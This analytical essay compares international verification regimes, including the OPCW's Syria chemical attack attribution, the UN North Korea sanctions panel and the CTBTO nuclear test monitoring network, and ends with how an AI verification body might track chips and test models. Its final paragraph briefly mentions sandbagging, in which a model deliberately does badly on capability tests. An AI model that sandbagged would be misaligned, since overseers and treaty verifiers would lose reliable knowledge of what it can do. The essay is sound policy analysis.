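In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW team to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed government forces for attacks with sarin and chlorine, and Islamic State for using sulphur mustard. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017, as the Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms* recounts. The OPCW still had a fact-finding mission, but its mandate was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

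Britain and 11 other states then called a special session of the OPCW's Conference, in which every member has a vote and none has a veto (Sanders-Zakre 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). On 27 June 2018 the Conference told the OPCW's staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, gives the count as 82 in favour and 24 against, with 26 abstentions. The required two-thirds majority excludes abstentions, so the proposal passed with 77 per cent, although the 82 states in favour were only about two fifths of the membership.

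In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), Russia announced its "categorical disagreement" with the decision, arguing that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that doing so intruded on the Security Council. The session had also discussed the joint team's findings. Russia objected that the OPCW had no right to assess a body it had not created (Russian Embassy in Nepal, *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions*, 2018). Syria also rejected the decision and refused to deal with the investigators appointed under it.

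The outcome depended on whether the new power required an amendment to the convention, which a single opposing vote could defeat, or an ordinary decision, which needed two thirds of the votes cast. Supporters pointed out that the convention already requires the Conference to oversee compliance and promote the treaty's purpose. It also requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text of the decision, acknowledges the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace. The investigators were to establish facts and leave it to the member states to decide whether Syria had broken the treaty.

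These replies are persuasive for Syria, where the members were asking about particular attacks. Russia's argument about the organisation's unity was stronger. In November, Russia and China proposed a text to undercut the new power and lost by 82 votes to 30, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails*. Members then had to vote on the OPCW's budget for the first time in its history, because Russia and Iran would not let it pass by consensus. Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding* reports that it passed by 99 to 27. A Russian minister had said the organisation's future was in doubt, but Russia remained a member.

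### How the investigators work

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It cannot compel anyone to cooperate, so it asks governments, aid groups and witnesses for material and searches open sources. It checks how relevant and reliable each item is and looks for a separate source to corroborate it. The team reaches a conclusion when the evidence as a whole gives "reasonable grounds" to believe it, a lower standard than a criminal court requires to convict.

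The team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) illustrates the method. On 1 October 2016 a chlorine cylinder hit a cave system in the opposition-held town of Kafr Zeita, injuring at least 35 people. Syria's government had suggested that its enemies staged such attacks, so the team tested whether somebody had placed the cylinder by hand. An expert calculated from the damage that it had struck the ground at about 120 metres per second. An object dropped from the top of the valley's sides, which were at most 30 metres high, would reach only about 24 metres per second. Tests found no trace of explosives that might have caused the damage instead.

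The team simulated more than 40,000 falls and was left with three possibilities, two involving a helicopter and one a low-flying plane. It ruled out the plane based on the terrain and the accounts of 20 witnesses. The opposition had no aircraft. The team then considered 13 air bases within range and excluded seven, six because the opposition held them and one because of its position. Satellite pictures showed the right type of helicopter at four of the remaining six. Witnesses, former pilots and military experts pointed to Hama, where an elite Syrian unit called the Tiger Forces controlled some of the helicopters.

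The evidence for the helicopter is stronger than the evidence that Hama was its base. Anyone with the measurements can check the physics, but the identification of Hama depends partly on people whose names the team keeps secret. The cylinder reached the OPCW only in April 2017, more than six months after the attack, so investigators had to rely on others for its earlier history. They did not claim to know who gave the order. Their fourth report, in 2024, blamed Islamic State for an attack at Marea, which is some evidence that they were not simply building a case against the government.

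Material from governments helped, but the published report does not show how much any one state contributed. The team hired nine outside experts from three regions, none of whom had worked on the attack before, and had staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. This makes it harder for one supplier of intelligence to decide the result. The team keeps its files on computers with no outside connection, and the system logs every change. It does not approach witnesses if it thinks talking to them would endanger them.

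### The Douma documents

The OPCW's most damaging leak came from its own investigators. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used in Douma on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France had already bombed Syria in response to the attack, so any doubt about it also cast doubt on their reason for the bombing. In May 2019 a group of British academics published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, who thought that the two cylinders found in Douma had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

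WikiLeaks later published a June 2018 email in which another inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that managers had rewritten a draft report so that it misrepresented the evidence. He said the rewritten draft overstated the case for chlorine, since the chemical traces were tiny, and left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted the gas. Other leaked papers recorded similar doubts among toxicologists. Russia, which had said from the start that the attack was staged, arranged for Henderson to address an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020.

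The next month, an OPCW inquiry found that Henderson had helped collect information in Douma but was not a member of the fact-finding mission, and that he had written his assessment without access to all the evidence. Whelan had belonged to the mission but left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. The inquiry also found that both men had broken confidentiality rules. Fernando Arias, the director-general, stood by the mission's conclusion. Supporters of the two men answered that the inquiry had dealt with the men's status and conduct instead of their science, and that the OPCW should let all the inspectors debate the matter.

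That complaint was reasonable, since scientists with less than full access can still be right. The best answer to it came in January 2023, when the identification team published a study of Douma after two years of work. The team considered and rejected the claim that the attack was staged. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports the team's finding that a Tiger Forces helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings and killed 43 people whom the team could name. The study rests on far more evidence than Henderson's assessment, and its conclusion is much more likely to be correct. It does not settle whether managers treated the dissenters fairly in 2018.

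Secrecy made the dispute worse. The confidentiality rules that protect companies' formulas and witnesses' names also hid an ordinary scientific disagreement, so when the drafts leaked, they looked like proof of a cover-up. An inspectorate could publish dissenting opinions alongside its conclusions, with sensitive details removed. Hostile governments would quote them, but secrecy didn't stop Russia from quoting the leaked ones.

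### Russian officers in a hotel car park

On 13 April 2018, six days after the Douma attack, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, trying to break into the OPCW's computer network. They had entered the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with an antenna and other equipment in the boot for intercepting staff members' Wi-Fi logins. The Dutch expelled them the same day and made the case public in October.

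The OPCW was then working on two cases in which Russia had a direct interest: Douma and the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, which Britain blamed on Moscow. The officers had also planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory tested samples for the OPCW. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called the visit to The Hague a routine trip, but the contents of the car make that hard to believe.

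The day after the arrests, Lavrov announced what he said were confidential findings from the Spiez laboratory. He suggested that the Skripal samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent that Western countries had possessed. The OPCW replied that a chemical related to BZ had been in a control sample it sent to check the laboratory's work. Lavrov did not explain how he got the findings, and nobody has shown that hackers supplied them. But Russia, a member state, had used part of the confidential laboratory data to attack a conclusion it disliked, and the OPCW had to disclose more of its procedure to respond.

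Here a member state was spying on the inspectorate, the reverse of what members usually worry about. It did so even though it already had a seat at the OPCW's meetings and received many of its documents. An organisation that stores intelligence from several governments, or a list of witnesses, is an obvious target for every other government. The OPCW was lucky that its host country had a capable counter-intelligence service and was willing to use it.

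### Syria opens its files

In its first report, in April 2020, the identification team blamed Syria's air force for three attacks at Ltamenah. Russia and Syria rejected the report. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to correct its original declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time a member had been punished this way. President Bashar al-Assad still did not cooperate, and the team still could not enter the country.

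The authorities that took power in December 2024 promised full access. In September 2025 they gave the identification team documents on the Kafr Zeita attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with any of the team's investigations. Other inspectors began visiting suspected sites. Syria had declared 26 locations, but by May 2026 the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might be connected with chemical weapons, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). That month inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The finds confirmed what the OPCW's staff had said for years, that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

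Access has not solved every problem. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before the OPCW could account for them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Inspectors had to leave the country in March 2026 because of security problems and resumed work later. The OPCW also depends on voluntary contributions for its missions in Syria. The donors are mostly Western and do not include Russia or China, so the states that voted for the work have not shared its cost evenly.

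In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration, and on 9 July the Executive Council restored its rights by consensus. Qatar drafted the decision, and 66 other states sponsored it. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, points out that Syria had not met the original condition, since 19 of the 26 problems with its declaration remained unresolved. The Conference had made the decision possible in November 2025 by letting the Council take progress into account. The Council was probably right to reward a government that was opening its sites, although a future violator may conclude that it can negotiate such conditions too.

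Syria has begun destroying the weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. On 26 November the Syrian state news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW supervision (Shatta 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). The majority's votes could not get investigators into Assad's Syria, but they preserved a team, its files and a list of unanswered questions until a different government let investigators in.

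### The UN panel on North Korea

The experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea had no such majority to protect them. The Security Council created their panel in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test. It eventually had eight experts, one from each of the Council's five permanent members, one each from Japan and South Korea, and one from another country. They investigated smuggling, arms sales and cyber theft for the Council's sanctions committee. Much of their information came from governments, and they added evidence from shipping records, satellite images, company documents and their own visits.

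Having a Russian and a Chinese expert on the panel gave its findings more credibility than an all-Western group could have given them. It also brought disputes between governments into the panel's work. In 2011 China blocked the release of a report that had already leaked. In 2018 the panel changed a report under Russian pressure, and the United States then blocked the altered version. Journalists regularly obtained the reports before publication. The leaks prevented any one state from suppressing a finding, but they also gave governments a reason to withhold information they did not want made public.

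The Council had to renew the panel every year. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted to do so, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Russia said the sanctions had failed and the panel had become a tool of the West. It wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions, which the United States and its allies refused to do. It is fair to ask whether the sanctions still serve a purpose, but Russia also had a reason to silence the panel, which was investigating Russian purchases of North Korean arms.

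The panel closed on 30 April. In its last days, its experts told the committee that debris from a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile. Russia had voted for the arms embargo that the missile's transfer violated.

### A replacement outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven governments created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team published a report on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia in May 2025 and one on North Korea's cyber operations that October. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) followed in September.

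This report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most are in China. Some of those in Russia build military drones, and others are there on student visas. The upper estimate of workers is nearly three times the lower one, so the team knows less than the precise figures suggest. It drew on information from the participating governments and published material. It warned 35 countries before publication and included replies that gave new information, which is a useful safeguard for a body whose members are all on one side.

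The findings have had some effect. In October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union drew attention to them and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the two countries that host most of the workers do not belong to the team, and it has no Security Council mandate to press them. North Korea calls the team a US-backed "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (2026), but it rejected the UN panel too, so its insults are little guide to the team's credibility. The greater loss is that a government that wants to ignore the team can now say it is ignoring eleven states rather than the UN.

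The MSMT has also covered less than the panel did, taking up one subject at a time where the panel usually published two broad reports a year. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes research by a human rights group in Seoul that found coal exports recovering through Chinese and Russian shipping networks. The end of the panel may have made this easier, but coal smuggling also went on while the panel existed, and how willing China and Russia are to enforce the ban probably matters more than who writes the reports.

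### Who has to vote, and for what

Russia opposed both bodies but could end only one, in large part because of their renewal rules. The identification team at the OPCW continues until member states decide otherwise, and its opponents would need two thirds of the votes to abolish it. They could try to cut off its funding by winning more than a third of the votes on the budget, but in 2018 they got 21 per cent. The North Korea panel's mandate expired every spring unless the Security Council renewed it, so one veto was enough to end the panel.

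The same veto power now protects the sanctions that Russia dislikes, because they have no end date and lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could block. The sanctions committee also still exists, and it amended an entry on its list on 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But the Council no longer has its own experts to tell it who is breaking the sanctions.

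A permanent panel would have been much harder for Russia to remove. But Russia and China could have vetoed the panel's creation in 2009, and an annual vote made it easier for them to accept because they could reconsider it later. States asked to create an AI verification body may want the same reassurance, and the most powerful of them will be in the best position to insist on it.

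## The nuclear test ban network: monitoring data shared with every member

All members of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests can see its evidence, so it rarely has to decide who gets access. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and 187 states have signed it. Monitoring stations around the world send their recordings to a data centre in Vienna, and any signatory can get both the raw data and the centre's analysis. The treaty has never come into force, so a preparatory commission runs the system for the future organisation, the CTBTO.

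### From a signal to a bulletin

The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories met the CTBTO's technical standards, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Work had not started on 13 of the remaining stations.

| Technology | What the stations record | Planned | Certified |
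|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |

The first three technologies can show that something exploded and where. Only the fourth can show that the explosion was nuclear.

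The centre's software searches each station's recordings for disturbances and works out which signals came from the same event. According to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, members get a first list of events within an hour. Better lists follow after four and six hours, as data arrive from more stations. Analysts then check every event, discard false ones and look for any the software missed, which cuts the number of events by about half. They publish the corrected list in a Reviewed Event Bulletin.

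The software next tries to screen out natural events. An earthquake typically produces small compression waves and large shear waves, while an explosion does the opposite. Depth also helps, because nobody can bury a bomb as deep as many earthquakes begin. But the screening often gives no answer. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who work at the centre, report that it screens out 32 per cent of events and classes 14 per cent as possibly suspicious. It has too little data to judge 19 per cent, and it does not screen the remaining 35 per cent because they are below magnitude 3.5.

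Radioactive evidence takes longer because particles and gases may need two weeks to drift to a station, and collecting and measuring a sample takes up to three more days. If the result is unusual, the centre uses weather records to work out where the air came from, according to the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*.

### The North Korean test of September 2017

North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that data from 36 of the network's seismic stations produced the first automatic detection, with an estimated magnitude of 5.8. Members could see the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. The organisation briefed them the same day.

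For the reviewed bulletin, released on 5 September, analysts used data from 131 seismic stations and raised the magnitude to 6.1. They placed the explosion within a 109-square-kilometre area around North Korea's test site. An inspection under the treaty may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors would have known where to look. The network also recorded a much smaller event eight and a half minutes later, probably the collapse of the cavity the explosion had made.

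The stations never detected any radioactivity from North Korea's 2017 test. The organisation had said that it could not classify the explosion as nuclear without radioactive evidence, and called it "consistent with a man-made explosion". Xenon gas from North Korea's 2013 test had reached a station about 55 days after the explosion. Governments did not need to wait for xenon in 2017, because North Korea announced the test within hours. They could also compare the organisation's magnitude with other measurements. The *Preface to the Focus Section on North Korea's September 2017 Nuclear Test* gives the US Geological Survey's magnitude as 6.3. This was an easy case, though, because the explosion was large, it took place at a known site and North Korea publicly claimed it.

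### Data from the organisation, judgement from the states

The organisation's caution in 2017 followed from the treaty. Under the text published by the CTBTO (2023), the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements" about any event, and states remain responsible for those judgements. According to the US government's commentary, reproduced in FAS's *Article IV*, the staff may not state any conclusion about whether a country has complied. The treaty also requires the staff to give every state "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to all stored data.

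The staff are harder to accuse of bias because they never declare anyone guilty, and member states can make that judgment themselves because they all have the same evidence. If a great power accuses a small state's neighbour of a nuclear test, the small state can look at the recordings instead of choosing whom to believe.

But a state needs seismologists to do so. A state without them may ask the centre to help identify a particular event, free of charge, and every other member may see the result. The organisation also supplies software and training, and helped two more countries set up national data centres in 2025. Even with equal access to data, Fiji isn't as good at reading seismograms as the United States. The United States also influences the centre's tools. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) says that the centre's new analysis system is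 based on software donated by the US government. Experts from 25 national data centres are testing part of it, which gives other countries a chance to find any flaws.

### The dispute over spying

Equal access covers only the organisation's own data. The treaty also lets states use their national technical means, which only a few of them have. This nearly prevented an agreement.

The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the negotiations, explains that delegations could not agree on what "national technical means" covered. Some took it to mean a country's own seismometers and satellites. Others included intercepted communications, and some feared it would extend to informants and spies. The United States, Russia and most European states wanted to use national information because the locations of the network's stations would be public. A country planning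 a secret test could calculate how large an explosion those stations would miss, but could not calculate what another country's secret sensors would miss.

China and Pakistan objected that a few states would control this evidence and could use it selectively. They also feared that a treaty accepting it would legitimise espionage. Pakistan's foreign minister warned of information that could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". The two countries proposed giving the organisation its own satellites, which would have met the first objection by sharing the images with every member, but most states refused to pay for the satellites.

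As compromises, France suggested giving national information less weight than the network's data, and South Africa suggested having the organisation evaluate the national information. The United States rejected both ideas and called the issue a "treaty breaker". The Clinton administration feared that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would otherwise tell the Senate that the treaty was unverifiable.

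The final text allows a state to request an inspection based on the network's data, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. The state must have obtained its information in a way consistent with international law, including respect for sovereignty. Russia understood this to exclude espionage. According to the US commentary, the words about sovereignty added no new restriction. As with the UN's later ban on "clandestine" methods in peacekeeping, governments accepted the same words without agreeing on what they prohibited. The word "technical" seems to rule out a request based only on a defector's story.

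China accepted this and then pressed for a stricter vote on inspections. The United States had wanted an inspection to go ahead unless a majority of the 51-member Executive Council voted to stop it. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel wanted the Council to approve each inspection by a large majority, because they worried about harassment and spying on military sites. The chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed a simple majority in favour, or 26 votes. China refused to sign on those terms, and in August 1996 the United States conceded a threshold of 30.

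Twenty-two Council members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless its opponents win a vote to stop it. The test ban treaty does set short deadlines, giving the Council 96 hours to decide and requiring inspectors to arrive within six days of the request. The Council can also penalise a state for a frivolous request, for example by charging it for the preparations.

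The American concession on votes and the Chinese concession on intelligence led to an agreed text, but the treaty has not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, despite the clause on national technical means that was meant to win senators' support.

### A working network without a treaty

The treaty cannot come into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each of the nine can block the treaty alone, much as one permanent member could end the North Korea panel. India had already blocked consensus in the Geneva negotiations, so supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

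States have nonetheless built and paid for most of the network. The 2025 budget was $139 million, and China got another station certified that year. The organisation has considerable legitimacy, judged by whether members supply money and access. Members also contribute out of self-interest, since the data are useful for tsunami warnings and earthquake research.

The host countries own and operate the monitoring stations. Safeguards against tampering make it hard for a host to send false data, but a host can still stop sending data. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and released radioactivity. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The test ban organisation said operators had reported communication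 problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that the accident was none of the organisation's business and that sharing the data was voluntary. By 20 August at least two of the stations were working again and sending their backlog of data.

Four Russian stations stopped sending data within days of a radioactive accident, which is hard to put down to chance, though nobody has proved that Russia switched them off. Stations also fail for ordinary reasons, and even in 2024 those that measure radioactive particles supplied only about 95.5 per cent of their data. But Russia had a motive, because the mixture of radioactive substances in the air could have revealed what kind of device had exploded. American officials later said it was a nuclear-powered missile. Russia could hide neither the blast, which seismic and infrasound stations had recorded, nor the gaps in the data, which other members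 could see.

### Two small events near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, near its old test site at Lop Nur. China denied it and said Washington was "fabricating a pretext" for resuming its own tests, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese research institute JIIA. President Trump had called for new American tests the previous October.

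Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation, responded the same day. In a statement from the CTBTO (2026), he said that the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this in China's defence in an interview published by the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

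On 17 February an American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the event at 9:18 GMT and its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the signal came from a network station in Kazakhstan. Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, with estimated locations almost 60 kilometres from each other. In this second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said that the data alone could not establish the cause with confidence.

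Both governments had used the network to support their case, but it gave neither much support. China's ambassador treated the lack of a recognisable test as a refutation, but the network cannot reliably identify explosions this small. The American evidence was no stronger. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the American think tank CSIS, found no sign of a test that day. It concluded that if the accusation was true, China must have muffled the explosion, which a state can do by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out that China tested a weapon.

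Floyd could have avoided some of the confusion by mentioning the two events in his first statement. He also pointed out that nobody can use the treaty's ways of settling such disputes, including inspections, until it comes into force. An inspection might not have helped in this case, because the United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, when the short-lived gases that inspectors look for would have decayed. The United States would also have needed 30 votes to send inspectors.

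### What depends on physics

The network can monitor a country that refuses to let anyone in, because an explosion there shakes the ground in neighbouring states. The station in Kazakhstan needed no permission from China. The staff also get constant practice from earthquakes, with more than a hundred on a typical day, so they can test their instruments and methods without waiting for a violation. Universities and national agencies can check the results with their own seismometers.

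The data are also relatively easy to share because of what they measure. A seismogram shows that the ground moved, but not how a country designs its bombs or where it keeps its troops. The tradeoff between transparency and security is therefore much milder than at a uranium plant. It was sharper for the radionuclide data from Russia that stopped in 2019, which might have revealed a military secret.

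Another treaty could copy the rules about who judges, who votes and what evidence may support an inspection, because they do not depend on physics. Equal access to monitoring data would be harder to copy for AI. Training a model sends no signal across borders comparable to that of a nuclear test, and the most useful records would be inside data centres, among secrets that states and companies want to keep.

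## What an AI verification body would need to find out

An AI verification body would need the inspected states' help to learn most of what it had to know, and intelligence where a state could not help or had a reason not to. An agreement to limit AI development would probably require the body to answer five questions, each using a different mix of sources.

| Question | Cooperation | Remote observation | Human sources |
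|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the AI chips? | Strong: declarations, counts and factory records | Weak: shows buildings, not chips | Useful: suppliers and technicians |
| Does a declared data centre run only permitted work? | Strong in principle, but some of the equipment does not exist yet | Very weak: shows that a site is running, not what it computes | Useful: engineers know what they ran |
| Do undeclared sites exist? | Weak: a state that hides a site will not point to it | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Potentially the best source, but unpredictable |
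| What can the models do? | Strong if the body tests the right model | Very weak: shows only what a developer releases | Useful: staff may know of a stronger model |
| Are researchers breaking the rules? | Partial: inspectors can visit laboratories and read logs | Almost none | The main source |

Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence services to reveal the broad features of a state's AI effort, such as its investment in chips and power supplies, and to help expose incomplete declarations. But they doubt that even hacking and spying could reliably track every computation in a rival's data centres.

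Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which record the data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which depend mostly on people. Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They also assume the rules cover projects that use thousands of chips for months. Most of the methods would work less well against smaller projects.

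A state that wanted to cheat would do so in whatever way the body was worst at detecting. Even excellent monitoring of declared data centres would therefore give little assurance if the body had no good way to find undeclared ones.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Tracking is easier because few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, count it again at the data centre and install cameras to check that nobody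 removes it.

States could start such inspections immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the inspections need a lot of staff and cannot be continuous. A chip could instead report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. The time it took to answer each server would limit how far away from that server it could be. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better security before anyone could rely on this method.

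Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave about a million chips with no known owner. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million would be enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each.

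Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 methods used by nuclear inspectors. Nuclear plants have to give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, and data centres could do the same for their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve soon, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. A database of open sources would be easier. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility, and analysts then remove irrelevant items. Independent researchers could build one for AI without government permission.

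### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

Suppose a company declares that its 10,000 chips spent 30 days training two models, which comes to 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors could rerun random parts of the training records on computers they trust and check whether the results match. Power meters and other sensors would help inspectors judge whether the chips did more work than the two models required. If the declared training accounts for 7 million chip-hours, at most 200,000 chip-hours are left for secret work, equal to running all the chips for 20 hours.

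To allow this check, the company would have to expose its training data, code and models, which are among its most valuable secrets. To protect these secrets, Harack and colleagues propose combining confidential computing with a neutral data centre. The two sides would build and guard the centre together, preferably in a third country, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

When the company trains a model, its equipment produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Nobody can work out the data from the string, but any change to the data would produce a different string. The company later sends the model and its records, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. Computers there check that the model and records match the commitment, so the company cannot substitute a more harmless model. The computers then run tests and release only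 the result. Both sides have reviewed the tests' code, although the inspectors may keep some of the test questions secret so that the company cannot prepare for them.

Some AI chips can already produce such commitments. Harack and colleagues suggest that the necessary hardware could instead be put in a data centre's network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method like this, in which the inspectors' equipment takes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work would have produced the same traffic.

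Automatic tests will sometimes give an unclear answer. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could then work inside the neutral data centre and look at material the company has agreed to show them. For each judgement, the assessors would send out one bit of information, a yes or no on whether the company has complied. They could signal it with a flag that people outside can see. A hundred judgements would reveal at most 100 bits, while a large model can take up terabytes, so nobody could steal a model this way.

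The assessors would still remember what they had seen. Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years, and also consider making them live in isolation, but admit that isolation would be unworkable in most cases. One-bit reports also raise a problem of fairness, because a state told only "no" cannot answer the charge, much as Iran could not answer detailed questions about documents it had not read. The body would need a procedure for releasing more information when a state contests a finding, and the state would have to decide how much secrecy to give up to clear its name.

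If the system worked, the body could learn what a declared data centre was computing without an informant or an intercepted message. Members could examine the equipment and the tests themselves, so they would not have to trust a government making an accusation.

### What does not exist yet

Harack and colleagues think states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They say work on a neutral data centre could begin now, but its security problems have no publicly known robust solutions. In their view, AI verification depends heavily on whether anyone can build one.

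Confidential computing is further along. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The pilot is encouraging, but its participants wanted it to succeed, whereas a government trying to cheat would attack the equipment. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would survive such an attack. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would cost $120 billion.

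With separate devices, the chips would not need to be replaced. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design and install some of these devices within months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the best network taps would require changes to hardware right next to the chips, and precise monitoring might take millions of sensors. Their estimate seems safer for an agreement between rivals, since each side would want time to test the devices by attacking them before relying on them.

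More access could make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart say most of their methods need years of research, but inspectors who can enter data centres could often do without the more advanced ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspecting whole laboratories, with inspectors working alongside staff and questioning them. This would be simpler, but the inspectors would see far more than they needed to. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) warns that the problem may get worse as AI improves, because better software can infer more secrets from the same monitoring records.

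### Finding out what models can do

An agreement might also ban models with particular abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. The body would have to test the models, and the neutral data centre could confirm that a developer had supplied the right one. But the tests may be inadequate. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages, and think that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even with perfect security. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

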